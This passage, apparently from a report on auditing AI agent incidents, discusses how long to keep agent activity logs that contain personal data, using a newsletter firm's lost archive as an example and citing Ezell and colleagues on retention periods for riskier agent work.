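The audit's own records raise the same problem, because activity logs often contain personal data. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period, and longer if an incident needs investigation. They cite the example of Anthropic, which at the time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected breach of its usage policies. A 30-day log of the newsletter migration would have expired at about the same time as the archive, five months before the firm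 noticed the loss.

Ezell and colleagues also suggest storing logs for longer when agents do riskier work, such as making purchases. The newsletter firm could apply this to any job that involves closing an account or sending a mass email. The incident report can contain a redacted log, with the full version available to investigators on request. Once the firm has settled any claims, it should delete the readers' details from the file and keep the findings.
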